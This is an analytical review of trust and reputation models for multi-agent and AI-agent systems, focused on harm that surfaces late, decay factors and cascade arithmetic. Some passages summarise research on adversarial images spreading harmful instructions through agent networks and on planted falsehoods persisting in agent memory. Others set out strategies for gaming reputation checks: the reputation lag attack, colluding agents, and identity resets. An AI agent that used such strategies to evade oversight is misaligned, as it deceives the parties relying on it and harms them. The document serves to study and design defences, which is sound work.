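# Modelling long-term harm in multi-agent systems: trust, reputation and costs that arrive late

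## What delayed harm, reputation and externality mean

A multi-agent system is a set of programs, robots or people that act with some independence and rely on one another for part of their work. Each member needs a way to decide whom to rely on. Computer scientists have built numerical models of trust and reputation for this purpose since the mid-1990s, and rating systems in online markets do much the same for human buyers and sellers. Most of these models treat a deal as finished once the client has looked at the result. They therefore leave out some harm that appears long after the act, which often falls on parties who had no dealings with the agent that caused it.

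In an invented example, a client agent at a logistics firm hires a coding agent (a program that uses a large language model to write software and deal with other programs). The job is to write a small script that converts the dates in a database that several firms share. The script passes all of the client agent's tests, and the client pays and records a success. But the script misreads one date format that no test record contained. Fifty steps later, where a step is one round of dealings, a new supplier's records arrive in that format and the script writes wrong dates into the shared database. A billing agent and a forecasting agent at two other firms read those dates and act on them. Neither firm had hired the coding agent or seen its script.

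### Trust and reputation

The client agent's trust in the coding agent is its private estimate of how the coding agent will behave, which it uses to decide whether to rely on that agent again. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016), a doctoral thesis in book-draft form, adopts Gambetta's definition of trust as the subjective probability A assigns to B performing an action on which A's welfare depends. Trust defined this way is specific to a kind of task, so Alice may trust Bob to repair her computer but not her car.

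Reputation is a record or score of past conduct that many agents share. Yu uses the word a little differently, for an estimate that blends a client's own experience with testimony from other clients. The usual method gives the client's own experience a weight γ between 0 and 1, and the testimony a weight of 1 − γ. Many authors set γ to 0.5, while Yu's model learns the weight from results. For the coding agent, no choice of weight helps. If a success counts as 1, then at step 49 the client's own experience and the testimony of every other client with a similar job are both 1, so the blend is γ × 1 + (1 − γ) × 1 = 1 for any γ. Testimony from more such clients would not change the result, because they too would have observed the agent before the damage.

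Nor is lying the trouble. *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (2012)

, describes almost all reputation mechanisms as dependent on honest feedback, and much of the field works on how to obtain it. The client agent's report was honest, but it came too early to reflect the delayed harm.

This rests on a premise that Yu lists among the field's simplifying assumptions, that a client can know how a dealing affected its own wellbeing as soon as the dealing ends. Yu gives examples of later work that relaxed other assumptions on the list, such as the one that every outcome is a plain success or failure, but none that relaxed this one, and Yu's own model keeps it. In the closing chapter, Yu writes that what matters to a truster may be the long-term impact of relying on someone, not the immediate outcome. The example is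 an investor who follows a planner's advice, watches the portfolio fall at once, and sees it rise far higher some months later. An investor who judged the advice on the first day might have called it a failure.

Yu suggests letting clients rate later, or letting them withdraw and revise a rating as evidence comes in. Yu also notes that both options have a drawback. The longer a client waits, the better informed the verdict is, but the more intervening events could have produced the result. That makes attribution (deciding which agent, and which earlier act, to blame for a harm) harder. Yu offered both options as directions for research and did not test them.

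### Externality

Yu's investor at least bears the gain or loss in person. The billing firm in the coding case bears a loss from a deal between two other parties, and economists call such a cost an externality: a cost or benefit that an act imposes on parties who took no part in the decision. A temporal externality is one that falls later than the act. (The usual term in economics is "intertemporal externality".)

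Either half of that term can occur without the other. If the wrong dates at step 50 had spoiled only the client's own files, the harm would have been delayed but not an externality, since the client chose the coding agent and accepted the script. If the script had crashed the billing firm's server on delivery, the harm would have been an externality but not delayed. The actual harm is both, which leaves two gaps in the information. The client, which rates the work, does not suffer the harm and may never hear of it, while the billing firm suffers the harm but cannot leave a rating because it was never a customer. Making the client wait longer before rating would close neither gap unless somebody also reported the billing firm's harm to the record. Economists' usual remedy, putting a price on the harm, also depends on this information, because someone must know how large the harm was and who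 caused it.

### Delay, persistence and cascade

Models of long-term harm often treat three separate properties as one. Delay, written D, is the number of steps between an act and when someone observes its harm. Persistence means that the harm accumulates and remains as a stock, like pollution in a lake. Cascade means that the harm triggers further harm in other agents or parts of the system. Small changes to the coding case produce each property without the other two.

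| Version of the case | Delay | Persistence | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong date appears at step 50; the billing agent rejects it and nobody stores it | yes | no | no |
| Wrong dates enter the database on delivery, in plain view, and stay until someone corrects them | no | yes | no |
| The script crashes on delivery, the programs that call it crash too, and all restart within the step | no | no | yes |
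| Wrong dates enter at step 50, remain, and lead other agents into errors | yes | yes | yes |

Harm can be delayed because the damage happens late or because nobody notices it earlier. In the coding case, no record is wrong before step 50, so checking the database at step 30 finds nothing, although a better test of the script could still expose the fault. In a second version, the script corrupts records from the first step, but nobody looks until step 50. D is 50 in both cases, but regular checks of the data would shorten it only in the second.

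How much harm persists depends on how fast it is added and how fast it is corrected. Suppose the script spoils ten records a step and the database's maintainers correct a tenth of the bad records each step. The number of bad records climbs towards 100, where corrections would match the ten new ones each step. If someone repairs the script when the number is close to 100, about 35 bad records remain ten steps later. Anyone who reads a bad record after the repair is harmed by a fault that no longer exists, and a model that ends the harm with the act leaves this harm out.

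### The branching ratio

For cascades the central quantity is the branching ratio m, the average number of further harms that one harm triggers. Start with a single corrupted record. On average it leads to m further harms, those lead to m² more, and so on. The expected total, counting the first, is

S = 1 + m + m² + m³ + …

If each harm causes m further harms on average, the expected total from one harm is S = 1 + m + m² + ⋯. Multiplying by m gives the same series without its first term, so mS = S − 1, and S = 1/(1 − m) whenever m is below 1. The total, including the original harm, is 5 when m = 0.8 and 10 when m = 0.9, so a modest error in estimating m can double the estimated total. When m is 1 or more, the series has no finite sum. At m = 1.2, the tenth round of further harms alone adds an average of about six harms, and the twentieth adds about 38.

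A typical fault causes fewer harms than the average of 5, because a few large cascades cause most of the damage. If the number of further harms that each harm triggers follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events), then at m = 0.8 about 45% of initial faults trigger nothing, and the standard deviation of the total is 10, twice the mean. An observer with a short record will probably have seen no large cascades and so will judge the risk too low. Chance also matters above the threshold. At m = 1.2, roughly 69 cascades in 100 still die out, and the rest keep growing.

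The formula assumes that targets never run out and that each harm is independent of the others. A real database has finitely many readers, so growth must stop at some point. The independence assumption is more doubtful, because agents that run on the same underlying model tend to make the same mistake with the same input.

The later a harm is discovered, the more time it has to cause further harms. Suppose corruption begins on delivery and each round of further harm takes ten steps. With a branching ratio of m = 1.5, the expected total is 2.5 harms if someone notices and stops the spread after the first further round, but almost 21 if this happens after the fifth, at step 50. With m = 0.8, the same delay raises the total only from 1.8 to about 3.7. The harm added by late discovery therefore depends heavily on whether the branching ratio is above or below 1.

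### Why networks of AI agents make this pressing

The fullest case for concern is in Hammond, Chan and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation among AI systems. They argue that errors that are tolerable in one system can compound in a network, and that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. They expect networks of AI agents to be faster and more densely connected than human ones, and larger because software is easy to copy.

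One of their own experiments shows how hard it may be to detect harm by checking a single link in a chain. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and after each rewrite they tested how many factual questions about the original the model could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Spread evenly, that is a loss of roughly 6% of the surviving answers per rewrite, which someone reviewing a single rewrite might well accept. GPT-3.5 was already an old model by then, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. The experiment also did not measure a branching ratio, since each text had only one successor.

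Hammond and colleagues describe an example closer to a true cascade. In a study by Gu and colleagues, one adversarial image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size because the spread was multiplicative. A count that doubles each round passes a million in twenty rounds. In another study they cite, by Ju and colleagues, planted falsehoods persisted because agents stored them and later retrieved them as knowledge. Researchers designed both attacks, so the results establish that these routes exist but not how often an ordinary bug would follow them.

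The problem remains even when one organisation controls every agent. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, examines such systems in its report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). It finds cascading errors and coordination failures, and warns that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues judged that most of the risks in their survey had not yet emerged, so much of their argument rests on small experiments and comparisons with power grids and financial markets.

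### Selection and sanction

A reputation system predicts conduct, so that clients can select good partners, and deters bad conduct by attaching a sanction to it. Economists tie the first function to hidden quality, or adverse selection. *Reputation Feedback and Trust in Online Platforms* traces the idea to Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons" and gives the example of an Airbnb host who conceals a flat's known defects. The second function addresses hidden action, or moral hazard, where a seller can do good work but is tempted to skimp. Dellarocas writes in *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* that the mechanism's objective in this setting is to get sellers to make a high effort as often as possible.

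Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied eBay after a change that made reports on sellers more accurate. If the change had worked mainly by exposing poor sellers, more of them should have left the market. The exit rate did not rise, so they conclude that the improvement came chiefly from sellers behaving better.

The coding case can be read either way. The agent's underlying model may handle unusual date formats badly, in which case clients need a prediction of how it will perform. Or the firm that operates the agent may have saved money by not paying for wider tests, in which case a sanction might have changed its decision. If the model doesn't change between jobs, a bad score can deter only the operator.

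Delay makes predictions worse because failures that have not yet surfaced are missing from the record. Suppose an agent finishes one job per step, one job in ten contains a hidden fault, and every fault surfaces 50 steps after delivery. After t steps, with t at least 50, the record can include failures only from the first t − 50 jobs, so the recorded failure rate averages 0.1 × (1 − 50/t). That is zero at step 50, 5% at step 100 and 9% at step 500, against a true rate of 10%. The error shrinks over time if the agent stays the same, but with a new agent, or an old name with a new model behind it, the record understates failures most when clients have the least other evidence. Many scores also multiply old evidence by a decay factor at each step, which changes these figures.

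Delay also weakens deterrence because operators discount future losses, and a longer record does not fix this. If an operator values a loss one step away at 98% of the same loss today, a penalty 50 steps away weighs about 36% as much as an immediate one, since 0.98 to the power 50 is 0.364. To outweigh a saving of 1 on tests, the penalty must exceed about 2.75, even if it is certain to arrive. It is rarely certain, because an agent can discard its identity, which Yu lists among the field's basic assumptions. An operator that expects to trade under a new name by step 50 would lose little from a bad score under the old one.

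Hammond and colleagues propose unique identifiers for agents, which would make reputation systems possible among otherwise anonymous programs. Identifiers would help with the discarded name if operators could not easily obtain new ones. They would not settle who should be held responsible for the wrong dates. The coding agent's developer did not foresee the fault, the client chose tests that missed it, and the database's operator let an outside script write to shared records. Hammond and colleagues point out that the law is unclear on who is liable for a single agent's unintended harm and how to divide responsibility when several agents contribute.

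The evidence on whether better models of reputation would help varies in kind and strength. Arithmetic and proofs hold wherever their assumptions do. Simulations show how a scoring rule performs in a world its designer built, and some experiments replace the designer's simple agents with language models. Records of human markets involve real money and consequences, but for people and firms rather than AI agents. Incidents with deployed AI agents are the most direct evidence but the least systematic. Several of the 2026 papers are preprints by small teams and have not been peer reviewed.

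## What a fading score can and cannot record

A fading score needs only two running totals. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave the version that many later designs build on. It keeps r, the amount of good feedback about an agent, and s, the amount of bad feedback, and computes

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. The agent is assumed to have some unknown chance of doing a job well, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, the updated belief about that chance follows a beta distribution (a standard curve for an uncertain proportion), and the score is its mean. An agent with no record scores 0.5, and one with seven good outcomes and one bad scores 8/10.

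Old evidence fades through a decay factor λ between 0 and 1. Each time an outcome arrives, the system multiplies both totals by λ and then adds 1 to r or to s:

- after a good outcome, r becomes λr + 1 and s becomes λs
- after a bad outcome, r becomes λr and s becomes λs + 1

An outcome k steps old has weight λ^k. With λ = 1 nothing fades, and with λ = 0 only the latest outcome counts.

Suppose λ = 0.9 and an agent does one job per step, always well. Its r settles at 10, the solution of r = 0.9r + 1, so its score settles at 11/12, or 0.917. One bad outcome changes the totals to r = 9 and s = 1, and the score drops to 10/12, or 0.833. If every later job goes well, the score after k more steps is 0.9^k/12 below 11/12. That gap halves about every 6.6 steps, since ln 2 / ln(1/0.9) = 6.58. Twenty steps after the failure, the score is back to 0.907.

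Exponential decay itself limits how much evidence a score can reflect. In *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) prove that the total weight of evidence cannot exceed 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the decay factor. At λ = 0.9, the limit is ten observations (their text says eight, but their proposition gives ten). An agent with 50 clean jobs and one with 5,000 both score 0.92 at this setting.

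### Why designers let evidence fade

The usual reason for fading old ratings is that agents change. Jøsang and Ismail illustrate this with 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the score ends at 0.5, although the last 25 ratings were all bad. With a forgetting factor of λ = 0.9, it ends at 0.14. Forgetting also helps agents that improve. If the bad ratings come first, the score ends at 0.86 instead of 0.5.

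Software agents can change abruptly and without notice. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, a single-author preprint about networks where language-model agents hire one another, Mittal (2026) points out that a provider can silently swap the model behind an unchanged advertisement. Last month's results may describe a different system. Exponential decay is also practical because it needs only the two totals, while most other ways of weighting the past require the system to store every rating with its date.

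Whether forgetting improves predictions depends on how often the agent changes. ElSalamouny and colleagues modelled an agent that moves at random between hidden states with different success rates, which in their example are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the agent never changes state, the best λ is close to 1. It is also close to 1 if the agent is more likely to switch state than to stay, because a long-run average then predicts the next outcome better than recent results do. Forgetting helps when states last a while but eventually change. For very stable agents, the error is highly sensitive to the choice of λ, and the researchers found no guidance in the literature on what a sensible value would be.

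Their analysis assumes that each outcome is known at once. Klos and La Poutré (2004) make the same assumption in their experiments in *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*, which extends the beta system to agents that keep no central record. They were motivated by crisis management, where they note that feedback often arrives late, but they gave their simulated agents immediate feedback and set delay aside as a separate challenge.

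Discarding old evidence is reasonable when newer evidence measures the same thing. But the coding agent's fault surfaces only after 50 steps, so a recent "good" means only that nothing has gone wrong yet. When the first late failure appears, the 50 successes recorded since may still turn out to be failures, yet a fading score gives them more weight than the one outcome that has been fully checked.

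The old failure may also still be informative. In the four-state example, suppose the agent stays in its current state with probability 0.99 at each step. On average, 51% of any gap between its current success rate and its long-run average will remain after 50 steps. If the probability of staying is 0.9, less than 0.1% will remain, and a forecaster who ignores the old failure loses almost no accuracy.

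### Dating the harm by the act or by its arrival

Suppose the billing firm's complaint reaches the record at step 50, and someone has correctly traced the wrong dates to the script. The record keeper must now decide which date to assign to the failure.

The first option is to change the delivery's recorded success to a failure. The failure then has a weight of 0.9^50, about 0.005, and the coding agent's score falls from 0.9167 to 0.9162. If the same fault had appeared on delivery, the score would have fallen 194 times as much.

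The second option is to enter the failure as new, so that it counts in full. The score then drops to 0.833 if the complaint replaces that step's outcome, or to 0.846 if a good outcome arrives in the same step and the system fades the totals only once. Jøsang and Ismail weight feedback by the order in which the system receives it, so in effect they date it by arrival. *Explaining Reputation Assessments* (Nunes, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail the reputation model FIRE, which also counts a rating's age from when the client recorded it. Neither rule was chosen with late harm in mind. Jøsang and Ismail have clients rate each deal once it is complete, so the date of the deal and the date of its rating hardly differ.

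Dating a harm by when it arrives restores the penalty but can make the score a worse forecast. If the operator replaced the faulty model at step 30, clients at step 50 see a score lowered by a model that is no longer in use. If the agent has left the market, the penalty has no effect.

Late failures may also arrive together. Suppose the coding agent had sold the same script to ten clients, and all ten began receiving the new supplier's date format in the same week. Ten bad reports in a row would lower the score from 0.917 to 0.374. The script had been equally faulty all along, but the agent would have looked nearly perfect to a client that checked the record just before those reports and very poor to one that checked just after.

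A third option is to leave each job out of the record until 50 steps have passed and only then start its decay. Late and prompt failures would then count equally. This resembles Yu's suggestion that clients should rate later. But the score would always describe the agent as it was 50 steps ago, and a newcomer would have no score until step 50. The designer must also know roughly how long faults take to surface, and for a new kind of work nobody may know this.

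### The size of the harm

In the simplest form of the beta system, a failure adds 1 to s, whether it spoiled one file or the accounts of three firms. TRAVOS, a descendant of the beta system, also records only two outcomes, which Nunes and colleagues name as a limitation. FIRE accepts any rating from −1 to 1, so raters can distinguish a poor job from a bad one, but they cannot rate a catastrophe below −1.

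A fading score can reflect the size of a failure if feedback is weighted. Jøsang and Ismail allow any weight and suggest basing it on the value of the transaction, so that a seller cannot build a reputation on trivial sales. But a transaction's value is a poor guide to the harm it does to outsiders. The date script was a small, cheap job, so a rule based on price would have given its failure less weight than an ordinary failure.

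Suppose instead that the record could weight a failure by the harm done. A failure with weight w takes the steadily good agent's score from 11/12 to 10/(11 + w), which is 0.476 for w = 10 and 0.090 for w = 100. These drops are severe, but under exponential decay the time they last grows only with the logarithm of the harm. With λ = 0.9, a failure of weight 100 fades to the weight of one ordinary new failure in about 44 steps, and each tenfold increase in harm adds only about 22 steps.

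### What the operator feels

An operator also discounts a late penalty, as in the earlier example with a factor of 0.98 per step. With a factor of 0.95, a loss 50 steps away has 0.95^50, or about 0.077, of the weight of the same loss today. The delay makes the penalty matter about 13 times less to the operator, even though the record dates the failure to when the loss arrives and counts it at full weight.

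The decay factor also affects how the penalty spreads over time. If the operator's income changes in proportion to its score, one way to measure the penalty is to discount the points lost at each later step back to the moment of the act, then add them up. For the steadily good agent, this gives the following totals.

| Decay factor | Failure seen at once | Seen after 50 steps, dated by arrival | Seen after 50 steps, dated by act |
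|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.9 | 0.575 | 0.044 | 0.0002 |
| λ = 0.99 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

Raising λ makes the score fade more slowly, but in the table it increases the felt penalty only if the record dates failures by the act, in which case the penalty rises about 34-fold. With arrival dating, the penalty falls by more than two thirds, because a higher λ keeps more evidence in the totals and a single failure therefore lowers the score less at first, though for longer. Without discounting, the total loss hardly changes (0.83 against 0.98), but an impatient operator prefers the loss to arrive slowly. These figures assume that the operator ignores the distant future and does not plan around the lag.

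### When the damage outlasts the penalty

The designer fixes how fast the score recovers, but how fast the damage shrinks depends on who repairs it. In the earlier example of the shared database, the maintainers corrected a tenth of the bad records each step. With λ = 0.9, the stock of bad records and the penalty in the score would shrink at the same rate, but only by coincidence.

Suppose someone has repaired the script, 100 bad records remain, and the maintainers correct 2% of the remaining records each step. After 29 steps, the coding agent has regained 95% of the points it lost, but 56 bad records remain. If each bad record misleads the same number of readers per step, more than half of the harm is still to come. By step 50, the score has almost fully recovered, while 36 bad records are still in use. A different λ would fit this case, but no single λ can fit all the harms the same agent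 may cause, which could also include faults that somebody corrects within the hour and the permanent loss of a trade secret through a leak.

A score may not need to track the damage. For a client that wants to know how the coding agent will do its next job, the number of bad records left from an old one doesn't matter, and a recovered score may be an accurate forecast. The mismatch does harm when people read a recovered score as a sign that the damage is over, or when the community wants the sanction to last as long as the loss. Some simulations therefore keep a second, slower record, or scar, alongside the score.

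### Other ways to weight the past

Besides exponential decay, ElSalamouny and colleagues name a finite buffer, which keeps only the most recent outcomes, and linear decay, which lowers an outcome's weight by the same amount at each step. Another option, a power law, gives an outcome k steps old a weight of 1/(k + 1). The weight falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so an old failure always keeps some weight.

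The table compares these rules for an agent with 1,000 jobs on record, one per step and all apparently good. It shows how far the beta score falls when one job turns out to have failed and the record dates the failure to the step when the agent did the job.

| Rule | Weight after 50 steps | Fall if the latest job failed | Fall if a job 50 steps old failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, λ = 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.0004 |
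| Exponential, λ = 0.99 | 0.605 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| Last 10 outcomes | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Last 100 outcomes | 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Linear, reaching zero at 100 steps | 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Power law | 1/51, or 0.020 | 0.105 | 0.002 |
| No forgetting | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The power law gives the late failure almost four times the weight it has under λ = 0.9. But it gives less weight than λ = 0.9 to outcomes up to 33 steps old, so it would suit late harm better and moderately late harm worse. A window gives equal weight to every outcome inside it and none to older ones, and an agent could clear a failure from a window of ten by rushing through ten easy jobs. FIRE combines a window with exponential weights. According to Nunes and colleagues, each client stores the last H ratings it has given, so a busy client loses its evidence about any one agent sooner than an idle client.

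No entry in the last column exceeds 0.01, and a limit applies to every rule that never gives older evidence more weight than newer evidence. If the outcome from 50 steps ago has weight w, the 50 newer ones weigh at least w each, so the total weight is at least 51w. Changing that old outcome from good to bad lowers the score by w divided by the total weight plus 2, which is at most w/(51w + 2). Since w cannot exceed 1, the score falls by at most 1/53, or about 0.019. No choice of curve under such a rule can remove this limit, because it comes from averaging one known failure with 50 newer jobs that so far look good.

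A heavier weight on failures does get round it. Let each failure add c to s instead of 1, and suppose a fraction p of the agent's jobs fail. On average s settles where s = λs + cp, which gives s = cp/(1 − λ), and by the same reasoning r settles at (1 − p)/(1 − λ). With both totals at these averages, the steady score is

[(1 − p)/(1 − λ) + 1] / [(1 − p + cp)/(1 − λ) + 2].

For λ = 0.9 and one failure in ten jobs, the steady score is 0.833 when c = 1 and 0.625 when c = 5. With c = 5 the score no longer estimates the agent's success rate, which is still 90%, though it may serve better as a warning. If the record dates each failure from when the agent acted, late harm needs a much larger multiplier: c must be 194 for a 50-step-old failure to count as much as a new one without the multiplier. With c = 194, even one trivial failure that shows up immediately lowers a perfect agent's score from 0.917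 to 0.049. Applying the multiplier only to late failures avoids this, but multiplying a failure's weight by 0.9^−50 to cancel 50 steps of decay is the same as dating it from when the harm arrives.

### Expiry when the agent changes

If old evidence is discounted because agents change, a record could instead keep evidence at full weight until a change occurs. Under a rule Mittal proposes, when a provider replaces the model behind an advertised service, the earlier evidence no longer counts and the agent must prove itself again. Claims also expire, after thirty days in Mittal's example, and callers then discount or recheck them.

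This suits prediction better than steady decay does. If the coding agent still runs on the same model at step 50, its late failure counts in full whichever date the record uses, but if the operator has replaced the model, the failure is weak evidence about the new one.

It is weaker as a sanction, because the operator decides when to change the model. In the beta system, voiding all evidence returns the score to 0.5, so an update lowers a score of 0.9 and raises a score of 0.2. The rule therefore discourages improvements to good agents and offers bad ones a fresh start. Re-testing reduces the gain, but the tests Mittal describes use tasks whose answers the caller already knows, and an agent with a fault like the one in the date script would pass them. The update may also leave the cause of a low score in place, since an operator that saved money on testing the old model may do the same with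 the new one. Keeping a separate record for the operator would preserve that pattern, which a record kept by model version would miss.

The trigger also works only if the network can detect model changes that nobody has announced, since Mittal complains that providers can change models in secret. The proposal includes such detection but no measurements of it. Mittal's small simulation uses invented reliabilities and varies the cost of screening agents and the length of delegation chains, but not the expiry rule.

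### Decay in recent agent systems

Designers still use decay for language-model agents. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which regulators monitor agents and keep tamper-evident commitments to the records on a blockchain. The system's reputation module combines Bayesian updating with decay that favours recent behaviour. The paper gives no decay rate, and its experiments measured attack detection and processing time, not the quality of the scores. The regulator also keeps the raw records in a separate database, which would help with late harm because an investigator could still look up a job from 50 steps ago after its effect on the score has faded.

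Decay does a different job in Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, another single-author preprint. A skill here is a third-party add-on that gives an agent a new ability, such as searching files. Bhardwaj's formula is

T(t) = T₀ × e^(−0.01t),

where T₀ is the skill's trust score at its last update and t is the number of days since then. The default rate of 0.01 a day corresponds to a decay factor of 0.99 a day and halves trust in about 69 days. The formula fades good standing, not a bad record. Trust in a neglected skill falls towards zero, on the reasoning that unrepaired weaknesses build up, whereas in the beta system a bad mark wears off as good outcomes accumulate. A skill that starts at 1 would drop out of the top trust level, which begins at 0.75, after 29 days.

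An update restarts the clock, and the system reassesses the skill on current data. Past security incidents affect only one of four signals, which has a default weight of 0.2. If a late harm reduced that signal to 0 while the other three stayed at 1, a skill that depends on no others would score 0.8 on its next update and return to the top level. In practice, the community signal would probably fall too, since it includes reports of problems. The current software computes trust only from local observations, so reports of late harm from elsewhere would not yet affect the score.

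### Which faults belong to decay

Setting λ to 1 turns off decay, which shows which of the score's faults decay causes. It no longer matters whether a failure is dated by act or by arrival, because it counts the same whenever it happened. The score can no longer recover while the damage continues. However, the mark now outlasts the damage, staying on the record after the maintainers have corrected every date, although each new job dilutes it. After 1,000 jobs, one failure lowers the score by only 0.001.

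Delay is as much of a problem as before, because the record is clean at step 49 and an operator that discounts by 0.95 a step gives the penalty a thirteenth of its full weight. A two-valued rating is also still the same for a spoiled file as for a spoiled database.

Without decay, an agent with a bad record gains more by taking a new name. Suppose an agent fails 100 jobs in a row and then does seven good ones. With λ = 0.9, its score is 0.52 under its old name, but would be 0.86 if it had done the seven good jobs under a new name. With λ = 1, which means no decay, the scores are 0.07 and 0.89. Decay here more than halves the advantage of a new name, and any replacement for decay would have to preserve this benefit. Jøsang and Ismail leave the problem out of their model by assuming that the system authenticates every agent and that no agent can change its identity.

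## Proofs about late information and short memory

An operator that knows how a score works can plan around it, so a rule that works well against agents with fixed habits may work badly against one that chooses when to cheat. Computer scientists and economists have proved several results about these strategic agents. Some show that late information or short memory rewards bad conduct, and others show that cooperation can continue despite both. The results differ mainly in their assumptions about who learns what and when.

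### Behaving well, waiting, then cheating

*The Reputation Lag Attack* (Sirur and Muller, 2019) models an attacker that exploits the time bad news takes to travel. The other users form a network in which each pair talks at random times, at some average rate, and shares everything they know about the attacker. The attacker also gets chances to act at random times, and each time it can deal honestly with a user, cheat one, or do nothing. Users decide whether to accept a deal based on how many good and bad deeds they have heard of. The model allows any decision rule in which good deeds count in the attacker's favour, bad deeds count against it, and users accept strangers. An attack succeeds when the attacker gains more than it would if every user learned of every deed immediately.

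In their first theorem, Sirur and Muller prove that an attacker can rearrange any plan in which no user refuses a move so that the good deeds come first, then the waiting, then the cheating, and no user will end up with a lower opinion of the attacker than under the original plan. They prove this by swapping neighbouring moves. If a cheat comes just before a good deed, swapping them gives news of the good deed more time to spread and news of the cheat less. Users count deeds without regard to their dates, so neither change can hurt the attacker, and repeated swaps produce the order in the theorem.

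A small example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose an attacker does one honest job for each of five users out of ten, and every user accepts a deal as long as the dishonest deals they know of do not outnumber the honest ones. If the attacker then cheats faster than news can travel, those five users accept two dishonest deals each and the other five accept one each, for a total of 15. If it first waits until all ten have heard of all five honest jobs, each user accepts six, for a total of 60. If news of the cheating spread instantly after that wait, the total would be six.

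The second theorem is that once the attacker's good reputation has reached every user, more communication among users can never help the attacker. Any extra message can then only spread news of its cheating. The theorem needs this condition because earlier in the attack, faster communication also spreads the good reputation.

Sirur and Muller also sketch a proof that it is NP-hard to decide whether an attacker can carry out a given number of cheats. No known method solves every case in reasonable time, even for an attacker that knows in advance when users will talk. They conclude that a perfect attack is computationally infeasible. An imperfect attack can still do harm. Sirur, in a 2022 summary of a doctoral thesis also called *The Reputation Lag Attack*, reports simulations in which a fast enough attacker achieved the maximum number of cheats by waiting only as long as one good deed took,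 on average, to spread. The attacker's speed mattered most, and waiting at random moments backfired because news of earlier cheats spread in the meantime.

Sirur separates two kinds of delay. In propagation lag, the victim knows of the harm but others have not yet heard about it. In evaluation lag, even the victim cannot yet judge the work. The faulty date script is a case of evaluation lag, so the second theorem does not help its victims. A central platform such as eBay shortens propagation lag, but Sirur notes that it does not shorten evaluation lag.

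Limiting the number of jobs an agent can take would reduce the damage from both. An agent that sells one script per step delivers 50 before the first fault appears, while an agent limited to one job every five steps delivers ten. Sirur suggests such limits but warns that an attacker who times a wait well may get round them. The limits also slow down honest agents. It is unclear how much protection real networks need, because Sirur and Muller found no well-reported instance of the attack.

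### Whether decay weakens the attack

The swapping proof fails if old evidence fades, because a good deed then loses weight while the attacker waits. Suppose the ten users multiply old evidence by λ = 0.9 at each step and the news takes 20 steps to reach them all. The five honest jobs then have a total weight of 5 × 0.9^20, or 0.61. Each user accepts one cheat and refuses the next, so the attacker gets ten cheats instead of 60 and would have done better not to wait.

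This counts in favour of decay, although Sirur and Muller only remark on it and prove nothing about it. The example also makes decay look more effective than it is, because it assumes that the attacker does no honest work during the wait. An attacker that kept doing small honest jobs would stop its reputation from decaying, though the jobs would take some resources.

Sirur suggests that users discount older good actions as one form of decay. In principle, they could do this without forgetting old harm, but they would have to discount failures too, only more slowly, or the score would soon be useless. For example, if λ = 0.9 for successes and failures are never discounted, an agent that steadily fails one job in ten would have about 9 on the good side and 100 on the bad side after 1,000 jobs, which gives a beta score of 0.09.

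Decay can also help dishonest agents who collude. Konorski, in *Trust Dynamics Analysis of CTR Scheme Subversion under Virtual Anonymity*, simulated a population in which a quarter of the agents colluded by serving one another fully and giving one another high ratings. A central system sorted all agents into a high-trust and a low-trust group. In one setting, lowering the decay factor from 1 to 0.8 made the system rank the colluders above the honest agents. At 0.6, trust collapsed and agents stopped serving one another. Strong decay leaves few reports with much weight, which makes the system sort agents incorrectly. These were individual runs, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

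### Why full records do not preserve a reputation

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) prove in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that, when results are noisy, a reputation does not last even if the designer keeps every result for ever.

In the main example, a long-lived seller meets a series of buyers who each buy once. The seller chooses whether to work hard or shirk, and the buyer chooses whether to trust the seller. If the buyer trusts, the seller earns 2 from working hard and 3 from shirking. If the buyer does not trust, the seller earns 0 from working hard and 1 from shirking. Buyers gain by trusting only if the seller works hard. In a single meeting, the seller would therefore shirk and the buyer would withhold trust, and each would get 1. Buyers cannot see the seller's effort, only a result that is good more often after hard work.

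Buyers also don't know whether they face a committed seller that always works hard or an ordinary one that maximises its own profit. Fudenberg and Levine showed in 1992 that even a small chance that the seller is committed benefits a patient ordinary seller, which can expect at the start an average payoff close to 2. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson prove that this benefit is temporary, because in every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) buyers eventually become certain that an ordinary seller is ordinary.

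The proof is by contradiction. Suppose buyers remained unsure forever whether the seller was ordinary or committed, despite an endless record. An ordinary seller would then have to behave almost exactly like a committed one, or buyers could tell the difference from the record. Buyers would trust the seller, and one more bad result would hardly change their minds. The seller could then shirk now and then with almost no loss of trust, and it would, so buyers would eventually learn from the record that it was ordinary.

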